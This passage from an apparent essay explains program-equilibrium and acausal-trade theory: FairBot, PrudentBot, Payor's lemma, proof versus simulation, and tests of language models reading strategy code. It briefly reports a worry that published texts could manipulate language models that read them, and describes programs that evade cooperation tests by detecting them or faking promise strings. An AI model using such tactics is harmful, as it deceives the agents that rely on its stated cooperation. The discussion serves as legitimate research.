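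FairBot depends much less on exact wording than Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with an identical text. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems prove everything that some common system proves, and that common system is strong enough for the argument. For example, two FairBots would still cooperate if one used PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and the other used PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

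### Defecting against a program that always cooperates

FairBot and the ε program both get $3 from CooperateBot when they could have defected and got $5. The ε program cannot easily test how an opponent would act against a version of itself that defects. Barasz and colleagues use DefectBot as a stand-in for that version. Their program PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets the $5. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and no opponent can exploit it.

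PrudentBot searches for the first proof in PA and for the second in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the stronger system to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would contain such a proof, because an inconsistent system proves everything. So proving that FairBot defects requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. A PrudentBot that used PA for both searches would never find its second proof for FairBot or for its own copy, and would defect against both.

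Programs of this type need some such test to tell FairBot from CooperateBot, even if bringing in a third program looks clumsy. Suppose a program's choice depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's behaviour towards it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with the program. It cannot tell them apart, so it must cooperate with both.

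Barasz and colleagues use a story about a cold to answer the objection that exploiting a program that always cooperates is unkind. You are ill and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital, where it might have started an outbreak, but it did not. With suitable payoffs, you and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Few people would reciprocate by going out and infecting their friends. Barasz and colleagues add that you might well negotiate with the virus if it could predict what you would do and mutate accordingly.

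No program, including PrudentBot, is the best possible. For any two programs of this type that behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot gets $3 and PrudentBot gets $1. They don't expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of "best" that disregards it.

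A more damaging example of theirs is a FairBot that cooperates only if a certain formal system, stronger than PA, is also consistent. The system is consistent, so the extra condition doesn't change what the program does, but it greatly affects what opponents can prove about it. If the system is strong enough, a given program that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with this FairBot. An agent may therefore be ready to cooperate and still miss out because its opponents can't prove that it will.

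### Searches that have to stop

As defined so far, FairBot would search forever against DefectBot and never defect, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating their agents as statements of arithmetic rather than as programs that run. Any real agent has to stop searching at some point, and it isn't obvious that Löb's theorem still applies when the search is limited.

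Critch's 2016 paper, published in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), shows that it does. The bounded FairBot searches all strings of at most *k* characters, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. If there were a proof within that length that it cooperates with its copy, it would find the proof and cooperate. So "this program cooperates with its copy" is still self-fulfilling, but only if its proof is short enough.

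Whether the proof fits depends on how its length grows with *k*. The proof has to include the number *k*, but even a limit of a billion characters takes only ten digits to write. The proof's length therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of *k*, while the limit grows with *k* itself, so the proof fits once *k* is large enough. Critch's theorem makes this precise for any statement about *k* that is true whenever it has a short enough proof, provided the limit grows faster than the logarithm of *k*.

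The result covers more than exact copies. Roughly speaking, a bounded FairBot with a large enough *k* cooperates with any program that always cooperates with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. It doesn't cooperate with a program whose code is too complex to analyse within the limit, however cooperative that program is. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it gives other agents a reason to make their cooperation easy to check.

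In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem, though they thought it might turn out to be easy. The 2014 text of *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* states that all its theorems hold for programs with limited searches, given the right parameters, but in 2021 Barasz and colleagues added a note that bounded versions of the results had yet to be proved. Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing logic was adequate for all of these bounded versions. They also called for a general method of tracking proof lengths, which would show how large *k* has to be in a given match.

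### What a program does when it finds no proof

The bounded FairBot defects by default. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and compare it with its mirror image CUPOD, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". CUPOD searches for a proof that its opponent defects and cooperates unless it finds one. It never defects against a program that cooperates, so one might expect two CUPODs to cooperate with each other at least as well as two DUPOCs do.

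Two CUPODs defect against each other when *k* is large enough. If there is a short proof that both defect, both find it and defect, so the statement that both defect is self-fulfilling. By Critch's theorem, PA proves this statement, so each CUPOD finds the proof, defects, and gets $1. The same argument, with "cooperate" in place of "defect", shows that two DUPOCs cooperate.

If *k* is 10, however, CUPOD can prove nothing of interest, so two copies both cooperate by default and get $3 each. Better reasoning therefore makes them worse off against each other, but it helps against DefectBot. With *k* at 10, CUPOD would cooperate with DefectBot and get nothing, whereas with a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it would easily prove that DefectBot defects.

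Critch and colleagues also study two programs that search for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects". For large *k*, the results against a copy are as follows:

| Program | Default | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | defect | both cooperate |
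| CIMCIC | defect | both cooperate |
| CUPOD | cooperate | both defect |
| DIMCID | cooperate | both defect |

DUPOC and CIMCIC also cooperate with each other, and CUPOD and DIMCID defect against each other. Mixed pairs are harder to analyze. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. Neither outcome is obviously self-fulfilling, and a proof would have to show that one program's proof search fails.

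CIMCIC's condition is much weaker than a test for dependence, the property that acausal trade requires. In logic, "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates" is true whenever the opponent cooperates, whatever the reason. CooperateBot therefore meets the condition, even though its choice doesn't depend on anything.

The lesson about defaults may carry over to organisations. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that cooperate mainly because they understand each other too poorly to predict a betrayal. If they open their records to each other, each may become confident that the other will defect, and so defect too. Critch and colleagues recommend that an institution adopt DUPOC's policy before it reveals its inner workings. Two institutions with that policy could sign a prediction that both will cooperate. The prediction would come true without enforcement, because each side cooperates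 once it knows that the other will.

### Payor's lemma

The sentence *s* in the proof of Löb's theorem has little to do with how the programs work, and Critch and colleagues thought a more illuminating proof might exist. James Payor found a lemma whose proof doesn't need such a sentence: if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains the lemma with a group of people. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. The group is *trustworthy* if □x → x holds, meaning that if it proves it will cooperate, it does. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

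| Line | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. x → (□x → x) | True by logic alone | If everyone cooperates, the group is trustworthy. |
| 2. □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1, necessitation and distributivity | If the group can prove that it will cooperate, it can prove that it is trustworthy. |
| 3. □(□x → x) → x | The assumption | If the group can prove that it is trustworthy, everyone cooperates. |
| 4. □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 | If the group can prove that it will cooperate, it does. So it is trustworthy. |
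| 5. □(□x → x) | Line 4 and necessitation | Line 4 is itself a proof, so the group can prove that it is trustworthy. |
| 6. x | Lines 3 and 5 | Everyone cooperates. |

The proof never uses internal necessitation. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch counts about six lines of logic for it, compared with about 18 for an argument that must first prove Löb's theorem.

That post applies the lemma to three agents, each of which may use its own formal system as long as it includes PA. Each agent cooperates if its system proves that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does cooperate. The theorem is that all three agents provably cooperate. It follows from the lemma when □ is read as "all three systems prove". If all three systems prove that the group is trustworthy, then each agent's condition is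 met, so all of them cooperate. This implication is the lemma's assumption. The three systems together need not amount to a formal system of their own. As a reader pointed out in the comments on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, the lemma needs only necessitation and distributivity, and "all three systems prove" satisfies both.

Three agents can also cooperate by each looking for a proof that the other two will cooperate, but the proof has to deal with what the first agent can prove about what the second can prove about the third, and so on.

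Another comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* explains the idea behind the lemma. An agent considers what its opponent is thinking, but assumes that whenever the opponent checks whether the agent cooperates, the answer is yes. This assumption ends the regress after one step, whereas the ε program ends it by sometimes cooperating without examining its opponent.

For example, in the two-player case, let *a* and *b* again be the statements that the first and second programs cooperate. The first program cooperates exactly when □(□*a* → *b*) holds, and the second exactly when □(□*b* → *a*) holds. Logicians can check what follows from these conditions with a *Kripke frame*, a diagram of possible worlds joined by arrows. The statement □x is true at a world if x is true at every world its arrows lead to.

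Suppose the first program defects. Then □(□*a* → *b*) is false, so an arrow leads to a world W where □*a* is true and *b* is false. Since the second program defects in W, an arrow leads from W to a world V where □*b* is true and *a* is false. But □*a* is true in W, so *a* must be true in V, which is a contradiction. The first program therefore cooperates, and by the same reasoning so does the second. The argument stops after two worlds, one for the first program's reasoning about the second and one for the second's reasoning about the first.

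### Proving that a program will defect

These diagrams also show why it is hard to prove in PA that a program will defect. Some worlds have no arrows leading out of them. At such a world every statement □x is true, because there is no further world where x could fail. These worlds correspond to the possibility, which PA cannot rule out, that PA is inconsistent and proves everything. A program that cooperates when it finds the right proof will cooperate there, whoever its opponent is. PA therefore cannot prove that such a program defects, even against DefectBot. PrudentBot avoids this problem by running its second search in PA+1.

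In March 2026, a proposal for a PrudentBot in the style of Payor's lemma faced the same difficulty. Instead of using DefectBot, the new program would cooperate if its opponent both cooperates on the assumption that PrudentBot provably cooperates and defects on the assumption that PrudentBot provably defects. The second assumption comes closer to "me, but defecting" than a stand-in like DefectBot does.

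However, the program and its own copy defect against each other. To pass the second test, the program has to prove that the copy defects if there is a proof that the program itself defects. At a world with no arrows, everything is provable, including the program's own defection, yet the copy cooperates, so the program fails the test. The person who proposed the program concluded that the problem seemed fatal. Others in the discussion suggested repairs, such as searching harder for a chance to exploit the opponent before settling for cooperation, but they had not worked out whether these would succeed.

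### From proof to probability

An agent that reasons about a stranger is unlikely to prove anything and will at best be fairly confident. Confidence can enter its reasoning in two ways, only one of which is easy to handle.

The easy case is a program that acts randomly but can still prove things about probabilities. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. For large *k*, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or *q*² if their random choices are independent. If *q* is 0.9, these probabilities are 80 and 81 per cent.

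It is much harder to replace proof itself with belief, so that □x means "x has a probability above some threshold", because Löb's theorem then fails. Someone who thinks rain is very unlikely can be nearly certain that "if I believe it will rain, it will rain", because she knows she doesn't believe it will rain. If Löb's theorem held, she would have to conclude that it will rain, which is absurd.

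Distributivity fails as well. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of x and 90 per cent sure of x → y may be only 80 per cent sure of y. But Payor's lemma needs only a weaker form of distributivity. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, a March 2023 post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski points out that the proof uses distributivity only once, in line 2, where x → (□x → x) is a logical truth and therefore certain. If x → y is certain, y is at least as probable as x, so y is above the threshold whenever x is, which is enough to complete the proof.

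Demski was cautious about the result and asked readers to check his mathematics. His axioms are trivially consistent, because giving every statement a probability of 1 satisfies them. When he added an axiom to exclude that solution, he could not show that the system was still consistent. Sentences about their own probability, such as "This sentence is improbable", could make it inconsistent.

A November 2023 attempt to remove this doubt derived the lemma within an existing theory of self-referential probabilities. It then applied the lemma to agents that each cooperate once the probability that the group is trustworthy reaches their own threshold. No program could compute the probabilities this theory requires. The author later added a warning that the framing was somewhat confused and shouldn't be taken literally, though the core intuitions still seemed right. So a probabilistic version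 of the lemma remains plausible, but an agent could not use it.

Demski returned to the subject in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025), where he calls □x *belief* in x and □(□x → x) *trust* in x. By Löb's theorem, trust in x implies belief in x. By Payor's lemma, belief in x follows from a proof that trust in x would make x true. An agent that wants a good outcome can therefore arrange for either belief in the outcome (using Löb's theorem) or trust in it (using Payor's lemma) to bring it about.

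Demski objects that the first strategy is fragile. An agent that is confident in both PA and PA+1 shouldn't care much which it uses, but the choice can decide whether the agents cooperate. PrudentBot clearly has this problem, although two FairBots playing each other don't. He thinks Payor's lemma is more promising once agents are uncertain.

A reader of *Comparing Payor & Löb* objected to describing □x → x as reliability. The reader argued that an agent is fatalistic if it brings about a bad outcome x because it believes x will happen, and that it would do better to resist. CUPOD is fatalistic in this way. It defects because it has proved that it and its copy will defect.

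Demski also sees a gap in Critch's rule for groups, under which each agent cooperates if it knows that a shared belief in cooperation would make everyone cooperate. The rule applies to a known game in which everyone already agrees on what counts as cooperating. Demski tried to turn it into a general procedure that searches for proofs about each available action and takes the action with the best provable result. He managed this when □ means proof, but in that case the new procedure is closely related to the one based on Löb's theorem, and the connection between them relies on that theorem. He had no procedure for uncertain agents, and he doubted that his version generalised Critch's rule.

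The gap matters for the paperclip bargain because A and B have to settle how many paperclips are worth how many happy animals, and no action is labelled "cooperate". Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a problem of coordination or bargaining, but don't help solve it. If A cooperates only on proof of a generous bargain and B only on proof of a different one, each can search forever for a proof without finding one. The problem gets harder with more than two agents. In their example, three agents that can read each other's code must divide a prize, which they lose unless a majority accepts the same split.

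## Whether reasoning is cheaper and more reliable than simulation

Critch claims that distant agents can reach agreement with much less computation by writing arguments about each other than by simulating each other. Nested simulations fill the computer's memory, whereas an argument can refer to itself and still end. He cites his bounded version of Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma as support.

Both results show that the regress can end, but neither measures how much computation a simulation takes. The roughly threefold saving that Critch claims in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* is between two proofs, Payor's at six lines and that of Löb's theorem at about 18, so it isn't a comparison with simulation.

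The claim that simulation takes more computation than reasoning is therefore an inference from the regress. It holds for the simple copying program, which never finishes against its own copy. But the ε program also avoids the endless regress, stopping after an average of 20 runs per chain when ε is 0.05, so the useful comparison is between the computation needed for a proof and that needed for a few dozen runs.

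Filan told Oesterheld that the Löbian proof takes the same amount of computation every time, while the ε program needs more runs as ε shrinks. If ε is 0.001, a chain averages 1,000 runs, nearly all of them repeating the same exchange. Oesterheld agreed that this is wasteful but suggested that a compiler could help. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and it often simplifies the program first. One that recognised the ε program on both sides could skip the calls and draw the length of the chain at random. It could then detect that the length doesn't matter, because both programs end up cooperating. Filan replied that such a compiler is checking for proofs, and Oesterheld agreed that it looks for a few specific kinds, so in this case the simulation takes the least computation when the compiler reasons about the programs instead of running every step.

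### Finding a proof

A computer can easily check a proof by going through it line by line, but finding one can be very hard. The bounded FairBot tries every string up to its limit, and with an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of 100-character strings has 170 digits. A full formal proof that two FairBots cooperate would be much longer than 100 characters, so knowing that a short proof exists is little help to an agent that has to find it this way.

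FairBot's proof search takes the most computation when the opponent defects, because FairBot defects only after trying every string up to the limit without finding a proof. The ε program runs DefectBot once, observes a defection and defects.

Critch could reply that agents don't need to search blindly for a proof, because Payor has already found his lemma. An agent that knows the lemma can check whether its opponent has the form the lemma assumes and then fill in the six lines of the proof. This would be quick if both programs were as plainly written as FairBot, but it is hard to recognise the form in a program that somebody else wrote in a different way. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every program whether it cooperates.

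The same theorem also limits simulation, because it means no general method can detect whether an opponent's choice depends on its private random numbers. The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed therefore check only whether the opponent reads those numbers.

If a deterministic program halts, a record of every step of its run is a proof of what it returns. The shortest proof is therefore never much longer than the run, and it can be far shorter if much of the run doesn't affect the answer. This supports Critch's claim about how short arguments can be. But an agent that can't find a shorter proof has to run the program to prove what it returns.

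A simulator also has to run its opponent's computation as well as its own. Suppose the ε program plays against a prover, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". As Oesterheld explained to Filan, this is easy to prove because the ε program either cooperates outright or copies the prover's move. The two programs cooperate, but the ε program has to run the prover's proof search to find out which move to copy.

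### Opponents that are hard to analyse

Cooper and colleagues consider simulation the more practical method, mainly because it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Oesterheld told Filan that he really likes the proof-based work but wondered what programs one can prove things about in practice.

Filan answered that the proofs stand in for good beliefs about another agent, and that one hopes something like Löb's theorem holds for those beliefs too. Oesterheld also takes the work as a metaphor in this sense, with the mathematical model differing somewhat from what would actually happen. This reading makes the work more widely relevant, but it weakens the claim that reasoning takes less computation than simulation, because the six lines are a proof and Demski had no procedure for uncertain agents to do the corresponding reasoning.

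Programmers with little computing time have used cruder methods than reasoning or simulation. Filan took part in a tournament of short JavaScript programs that could read each other's code. Programs that ran too long were disqualified. Many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string that amounted to a promise to cooperate. Filan thought such checks were better than nothing, but Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, in about 2014, in which the winning program included the words other programs looked for and defected anyway.

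Reasoning has a clearer advantage in larger groups. Proofs using Payor's lemma are as short for three agents as for two, while simulators need shared random numbers to sustain some three-player agreements. But nobody has published a proof that agents using proofs and shared random numbers can sustain every outcome the folk theorem allows. Oesterheld told Filan he was pretty sure they can, probably by mixing the two methods.

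### Certifying that an opponent is nice

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a 2026 attempt to avoid both nested simulations and difficult proofs by testing the opponent for one property, niceness. An agent is *nice* if it won't try to exploit an opponent it believes will cooperate. A program that cooperates with nice opponents and defects against all others would be nice, so copies of it should recognise one another and cooperate. They would defect against a player who switched to an exploitative program.

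The first version runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. With the ε program as opponent, this takes only two nested calls. But a cheat can detect the test. The cheat runs its own opponent with nothing in the place where the other player's program should go:

- CooperateBot ignores its input and cooperates, so the cheat cooperates with it and passes the test.
- The testing program crashes, because it tries to run a program that isn't there. The cheat responds to the crash by defecting.

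The tester then cooperates and gets nothing, while the cheat gets $5. Blocking this trick wouldn't help, because an opponent that can see whom it is playing can always tell CooperateBot from the tester. PrudentBot also tests its opponent against a stand-in, but it is safe from such cheats because it also requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot itself.

The second version inspects the opponent's code instead of running it. The inspector replaces each step where the opponent would simulate it with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program can still defect. A nice program that works by simulation defects only when the simulation shows a defection, so the edit should leave it no way to defect. The ε program passes immediately because both its branches now end in cooperation. This check is still a kind of proof, but the edit removes the circularity that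 makes such proofs hard.

The inspector should replace only calls about the match between the two programs. Consider a program that checks what its opponent would do against DefectBot and cooperates only if the answer is "cooperate". The inspector defects against DefectBot, so in a real match this program defects. If the inspector also replaced the DefectBot call, the edited program would follow a path it would never take in a real match, and it would pass the inspection. The rules of the game must also stop opponents from disguising calls about their match with the inspector, for example by giving the inspector a second name.

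Even with these repairs, the inspector and a copy of itself both defect. The copy never runs its opponent, so there is no call to replace, and the analysis cannot determine what the copy will do. Treating inspection as another kind of call doesn't solve this, because the copy inspects an *edited* version of its opponent. If the inspector leaves such inspections unchanged, the two copies still defect. If it replaces them all with "cooperate", a cheating program can pass by rewriting its opponent's code to "defect" and inspecting the result.

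Payor's lemma rests on much the same idea, that whenever the opponent checks, the answer is yes, and with it the copies do cooperate. But □ covers any proof, whereas the inspector has to recognise every place in the code where a check happens. One reader of the post replied that a definition of fairness he had just proposed looked like the provability version of niceness.

The other remaining problem is a program called BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for at most one second, copies the result if there is one, and defects if time runs out. BudgetBot is nice, and the inspector correctly certifies it because the edit removes the slow step. The inspector then cooperates, but if its analysis takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects and the inspector gets nothing.

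BudgetBot can run out of time just as easily against the ε program, or against any program that searches for proofs. The ε program would at least probably detect this in its own simulation and defect in return. Another reader suggested giving each program an allowance of computing steps to share among the simulations it starts. That would cap the total computation, but a program that used up its allowance would still need a default action, and BudgetBot's default is to defect.

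### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) examines how agents would behave if predicting each other perfectly took no computation. It starts from Matching Pennies, a game in which ordinary programs cannot predict each other perfectly. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that predicted each other correctly, the loser would foresee the result and switch. More computing power does not remove this contradiction.

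Their solution is an imaginary device, a *reflective oracle*, that answers whether a program returns 1 with probability greater than some number *p*, even if the program consults the same oracle. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below *p*, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself return 1 with probability greater than a half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

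With such an oracle, two programs that copy each other would no longer run forever. Each could query the oracle about whether the other is more likely than not to cooperate, and act accordingly. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both consistent, and the outcome depends on which oracle the programs have. Two FairBots avoid this problem because Löb's theorem guarantees that they cooperate.

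Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that agents who use the oracle to follow causal decision theory always play a Nash equilibrium. They therefore both defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, even though prediction is perfect and takes no compute.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects, but no ordinary program could compute one in general. For some limited sets of questions, a program can compute suitable answers by finding a Nash equilibrium of a specially built game. That game is bigger than the original one, with six players for two programs that each ask one question.

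### Rough models

People usually predict each other without proofs or simulations. Oesterheld told Filan that he may have a vague model of how Filan's brain works, but he can't run it. Institutions are more transparent because they have laws and constitutions. Some also adopt rules, such as never negotiating with terrorists, and a foreign government can use such a rule to predict a decision without knowing who will make it. Such models count as abstract reasoning, but they give probabilities instead of proofs.

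One sympathetic reader of Critch's argument suggested that distant civilisations might show recurring patterns that would make them predictable, just as ideas like "culture" and "economy" let us predict large numbers of people without simulating each one. A critic doubted that such patterns extend to every possible partner, and argued that trade with arbitrary partners would require a full and perfectly accurate simulation. The first reader conceded that this might be right, since some of the stronger arguments for such patterns depend on the physics of our universe.

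A single bargain doesn't require perfect accuracy. Suppose A copies the move it predicts for B and is equally accurate whatever B does. If B accepts that A's prediction depends on B's choice, B does better by cooperating if A is right more than 5/7 of the time, the same threshold as for an inexact copy.

The assumption of equal accuracy is the weak point, because a partner that knows where A's model goes wrong can defect in exactly those cases, as the cheats did with the tests for niceness. The critic's objection is strong if A wants to trade with agents of every possible design, since some of them will be able to exploit these errors, but weaker if A deals only with agents that have no reason to mislead it.

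### Language models that read each other's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models predict what programs will do by reading their code. Twelve models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84.2 per cent when every name was a meaningless string. The models therefore relied mainly on the logic of the code. They did worse on strategies that make random choices.

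Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got the correct answers by simulating the strategies, which takes very little time for scripts this short. They marked the models' reasoning against those answers, and the best model was wrong about one time in eight. Stronger models have appeared since and would probably do better. But the test leaves out the difficulty Critch's argument addresses. An opponent that always cooperates doesn't predict anyone, so there is no regress for reasoning to avoid.

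Language models may also be easy to manipulate through what they read. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game* (2025) proposes a game in which players publish strategies written in ordinary language. One commenter expected the winning strategies to be texts that make any language model reading them favour the writer, whatever the opponent's strategy is.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the open-weight model Kimi-K2 write programs that played each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage after the first, an agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the new program could read the opponent's current code while it ran. The programs then played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

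The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still responded to each other, since GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated only 9.9 per cent of the later programs as independent of the opponent's previous one. But the agents read the opponent's code between stages, so their programs had less need to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which don't need the opponent's code. One program in the coin game instead used a rough model of the opponent. It considered each possible move, assumed the opponent would reply greedily, and chose the move with the best resulting score.

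Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not include formal verification, so their results don't show how well proofs would have worked. Their agents could also learn from earlier stages, and their programs could learn from earlier rounds, but distant agents have no such history.

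## Agents whose programs nobody has seen

Civilisation A has never seen B's program, so it cannot run the program or prove theorems about it. A cannot even be sure that B exists. It has to base its beliefs about B on what it knows about its own part of the universe, so at best it can work out which kinds of agents are likely to exist, how common they are and what they tend to want.

The wiki entry on acausal trade at LessWrong, an online forum, suggests two starting points for reasoning about such agents. Greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, so an agent that has become very intelligent can infer that agents elsewhere probably have too. People also know that there are others they have never met who have similar goals, limits and ways of thinking. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld also suggests studying biological and cultural evolution,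 which might show what evolved agents tend to value.

A can learn different things from these sources. If most agents seek intelligence and resources, capable agents probably exist. But A cannot send B resources, so to trade, A needs to know what B values in places B will never reach. Evolution is better evidence of those values, although A can generalise only from its own planet's history. A's likeness to B is evidence of how B makes decisions.

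People are good at judging how far a similarity extends. In one of Oesterheld's examples, Anna injures her right arm and bandages it with her left hand. When Bob later injures his left arm, nobody expects him to bandage his right one, because Anna wanted to stop the bleeding and Bob has the same reason to bandage whichever arm is hurt. By the same logic, if agent A makes paperclips only because it accepts an argument for acausal trade, its decision is evidence about other agents that have considered the argument, but not about agents that have never heard of it.

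### Armstrong's rooms

In *Acausal trade*, a 2017 series of posts, Stuart Armstrong reduces the problem to a set of rooms. Each room has some probability of containing an agent. Each agent has a utility, a number that measures how well things go by its own values, and can act only in its own room. It may accept a lower utility to raise another agent's. The agents never meet, and they may be unsure what the others value. Armstrong assumes the number of rooms is finite and a fair bargain gives both sides the same benefit.

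Suppose two agents can each give up some of their own utility to raise the other's. An agent that has already raised the other's utility by *x* loses *x* of its own per further unit of help, so raising the other's utility from 0 to *x* takes *x*²/2 in total. If both agents certainly exist and both help by *x*, each has a net gain of *x* − *x*²/2. This is largest when *x* is 1, where each agent gives up 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

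Now suppose each agent knows that it exists but assigns probability *q* to the other's existence. If both follow the policy of helping by *x*, each expects to gain *qx* − *x*²/2. The best policy is to help by *q*, which gives an expected gain of *q*²/2.

| Probability that the other exists | Help each agent gives | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

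If an agent is half as likely to have a partner, a partner that does exist also gives half as much, so the agent's expected gain falls to a quarter. Armstrong calls this the *double decrease*.

The number of agents has a weaker effect. With *n* partners that certainly exist, an agent gives up *n*/2 and receives *n*, for a net gain of *n*/2, so halving the number of partners only halves the gain. The gain falls faster if a single act can help several agents using fewer resources than helping each one separately.

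The calculation assumes complete dependence, meaning that the partner, if it exists, helps exactly as much as the agent does. If the partner's help rises by only *d* for each unit the agent gives, the best amount to give is *qd*. Weak dependence therefore reduces the amount traded in the same way as doubt about whether the partner exists.

In a later instalment of *Acausal trade*, Armstrong imagines disembodied souls who negotiate before the universe begins. If two souls are equally likely to be born, each promises to give a full unit of help if it is born, and there is no double decrease. Suppose each is born with probability 0.1. A soul then has a 0.1 chance of losing 1/2 by helping and a 0.1 chance that the other will promote its values by 1, so it gains 0.05 on average. But once it exists, it loses 1/2 by keeping the promise and has only a 0.1 chance of gaining 1, so it loses 0.4 on average.

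Armstrong's basic model excludes such promises. An agent owes nothing to agents that might have existed but don't. Each agent then helps until the cost of one more unit of help equals the probability, given its own existence, that the other agent exists, and the double decrease returns. If the two agents could never both exist, neither gives anything.

### Other ways the trade can fail

Some values are much easier to trade than others. If one agent likes staples and another likes green things, both can make green staples while giving up almost nothing. An agent that wants more green in the universe and one that wants less can only offer each other restraint, and an agent whose values others can damage may receive threats instead of offers. Distance rules out some trades. Someone who wants every member of a network to know every other member's name gains nothing from a second network in a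 region her own network can't reach.

Agents may also disagree about what is fair. Armstrong expects agents that accept many notions of fairness to have the most partners, though they will probably get less from each one. Others may join only if trading leaves them better off than not trading. In *Acausal trade* he points out that this makes the double decrease worse, because each agent that stays out reduces what the rest can expect.

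Distant agents can only estimate what the inhabitants of the universe are typically like, and an unusual agent has no way to tell them that it exists. It may be able to work out who its ideal partners would be, and also that they consider agents like it too rare to be worth trading with. It then has little to gain from trading and little to lose by defecting. If every agent were unusual enough, nobody would trade.

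Designers can also build an agent that ignores such offers. In Armstrong's method, a random event decides whether the agent is switched on, and the designers reward it only for improvements that happen because it was switched on. Distant agents cannot observe the event, so they would offer the same help either way. The agent gets no credit for that help, so it has no reason to seek it.

### The two-way objection

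Suppose A concludes that B probably exists, wants paperclips, and is caring for animals hoping someone will make paperclips. A can make the paperclips or save the metal. If B cares for the animals either way, A does better by saving the metal.

Unlike the sponsor who reads the charity's books, B can't observe what A does. A therefore has a reason to act only if B's expectation of A depends on what A does. Likewise, B has a reason to look after animals only if A's expectation of B depends on what B does.

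B can predict A's choice accurately without the prediction depending much on that choice. B might correctly predict that A will make paperclips because nine out of ten civilisations like A do. If A alone changed its mind, that proportion would hardly change, and neither would B's prediction. B's estimate is about a kind of agent, so A's choice bears on it only to the extent that other agents of that kind reason as A does.

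The ε program uses simulation and FairBot uses proof to create dependence between agents that can have nothing else in common, but both methods need the opponent's code. Critch prefers arguments to simulations, but this doesn't solve the problem, because an argument about B must also explain why B's choice depends on A's. For agents that have never seen each other's programs, the main remaining candidate for a source of dependence is similar reasoning.

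### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld's argument for cooperating with distant civilisations relies only on their reasoning being similar to ours. He called this multiverse-wide superrationality. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* has the now-standard name in its title.

When inviting comments on a draft of his paper, Oesterheld answered the worry that B can't check what A has done by noting that a player who faces her own copy can't check what the copy does either. It is enough, he argued, for her to know before she chooses that the copy reasons about such problems the way she does.

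An agent may have reason to help a civilisation that it knows can never return the favour. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C will decide to help A.

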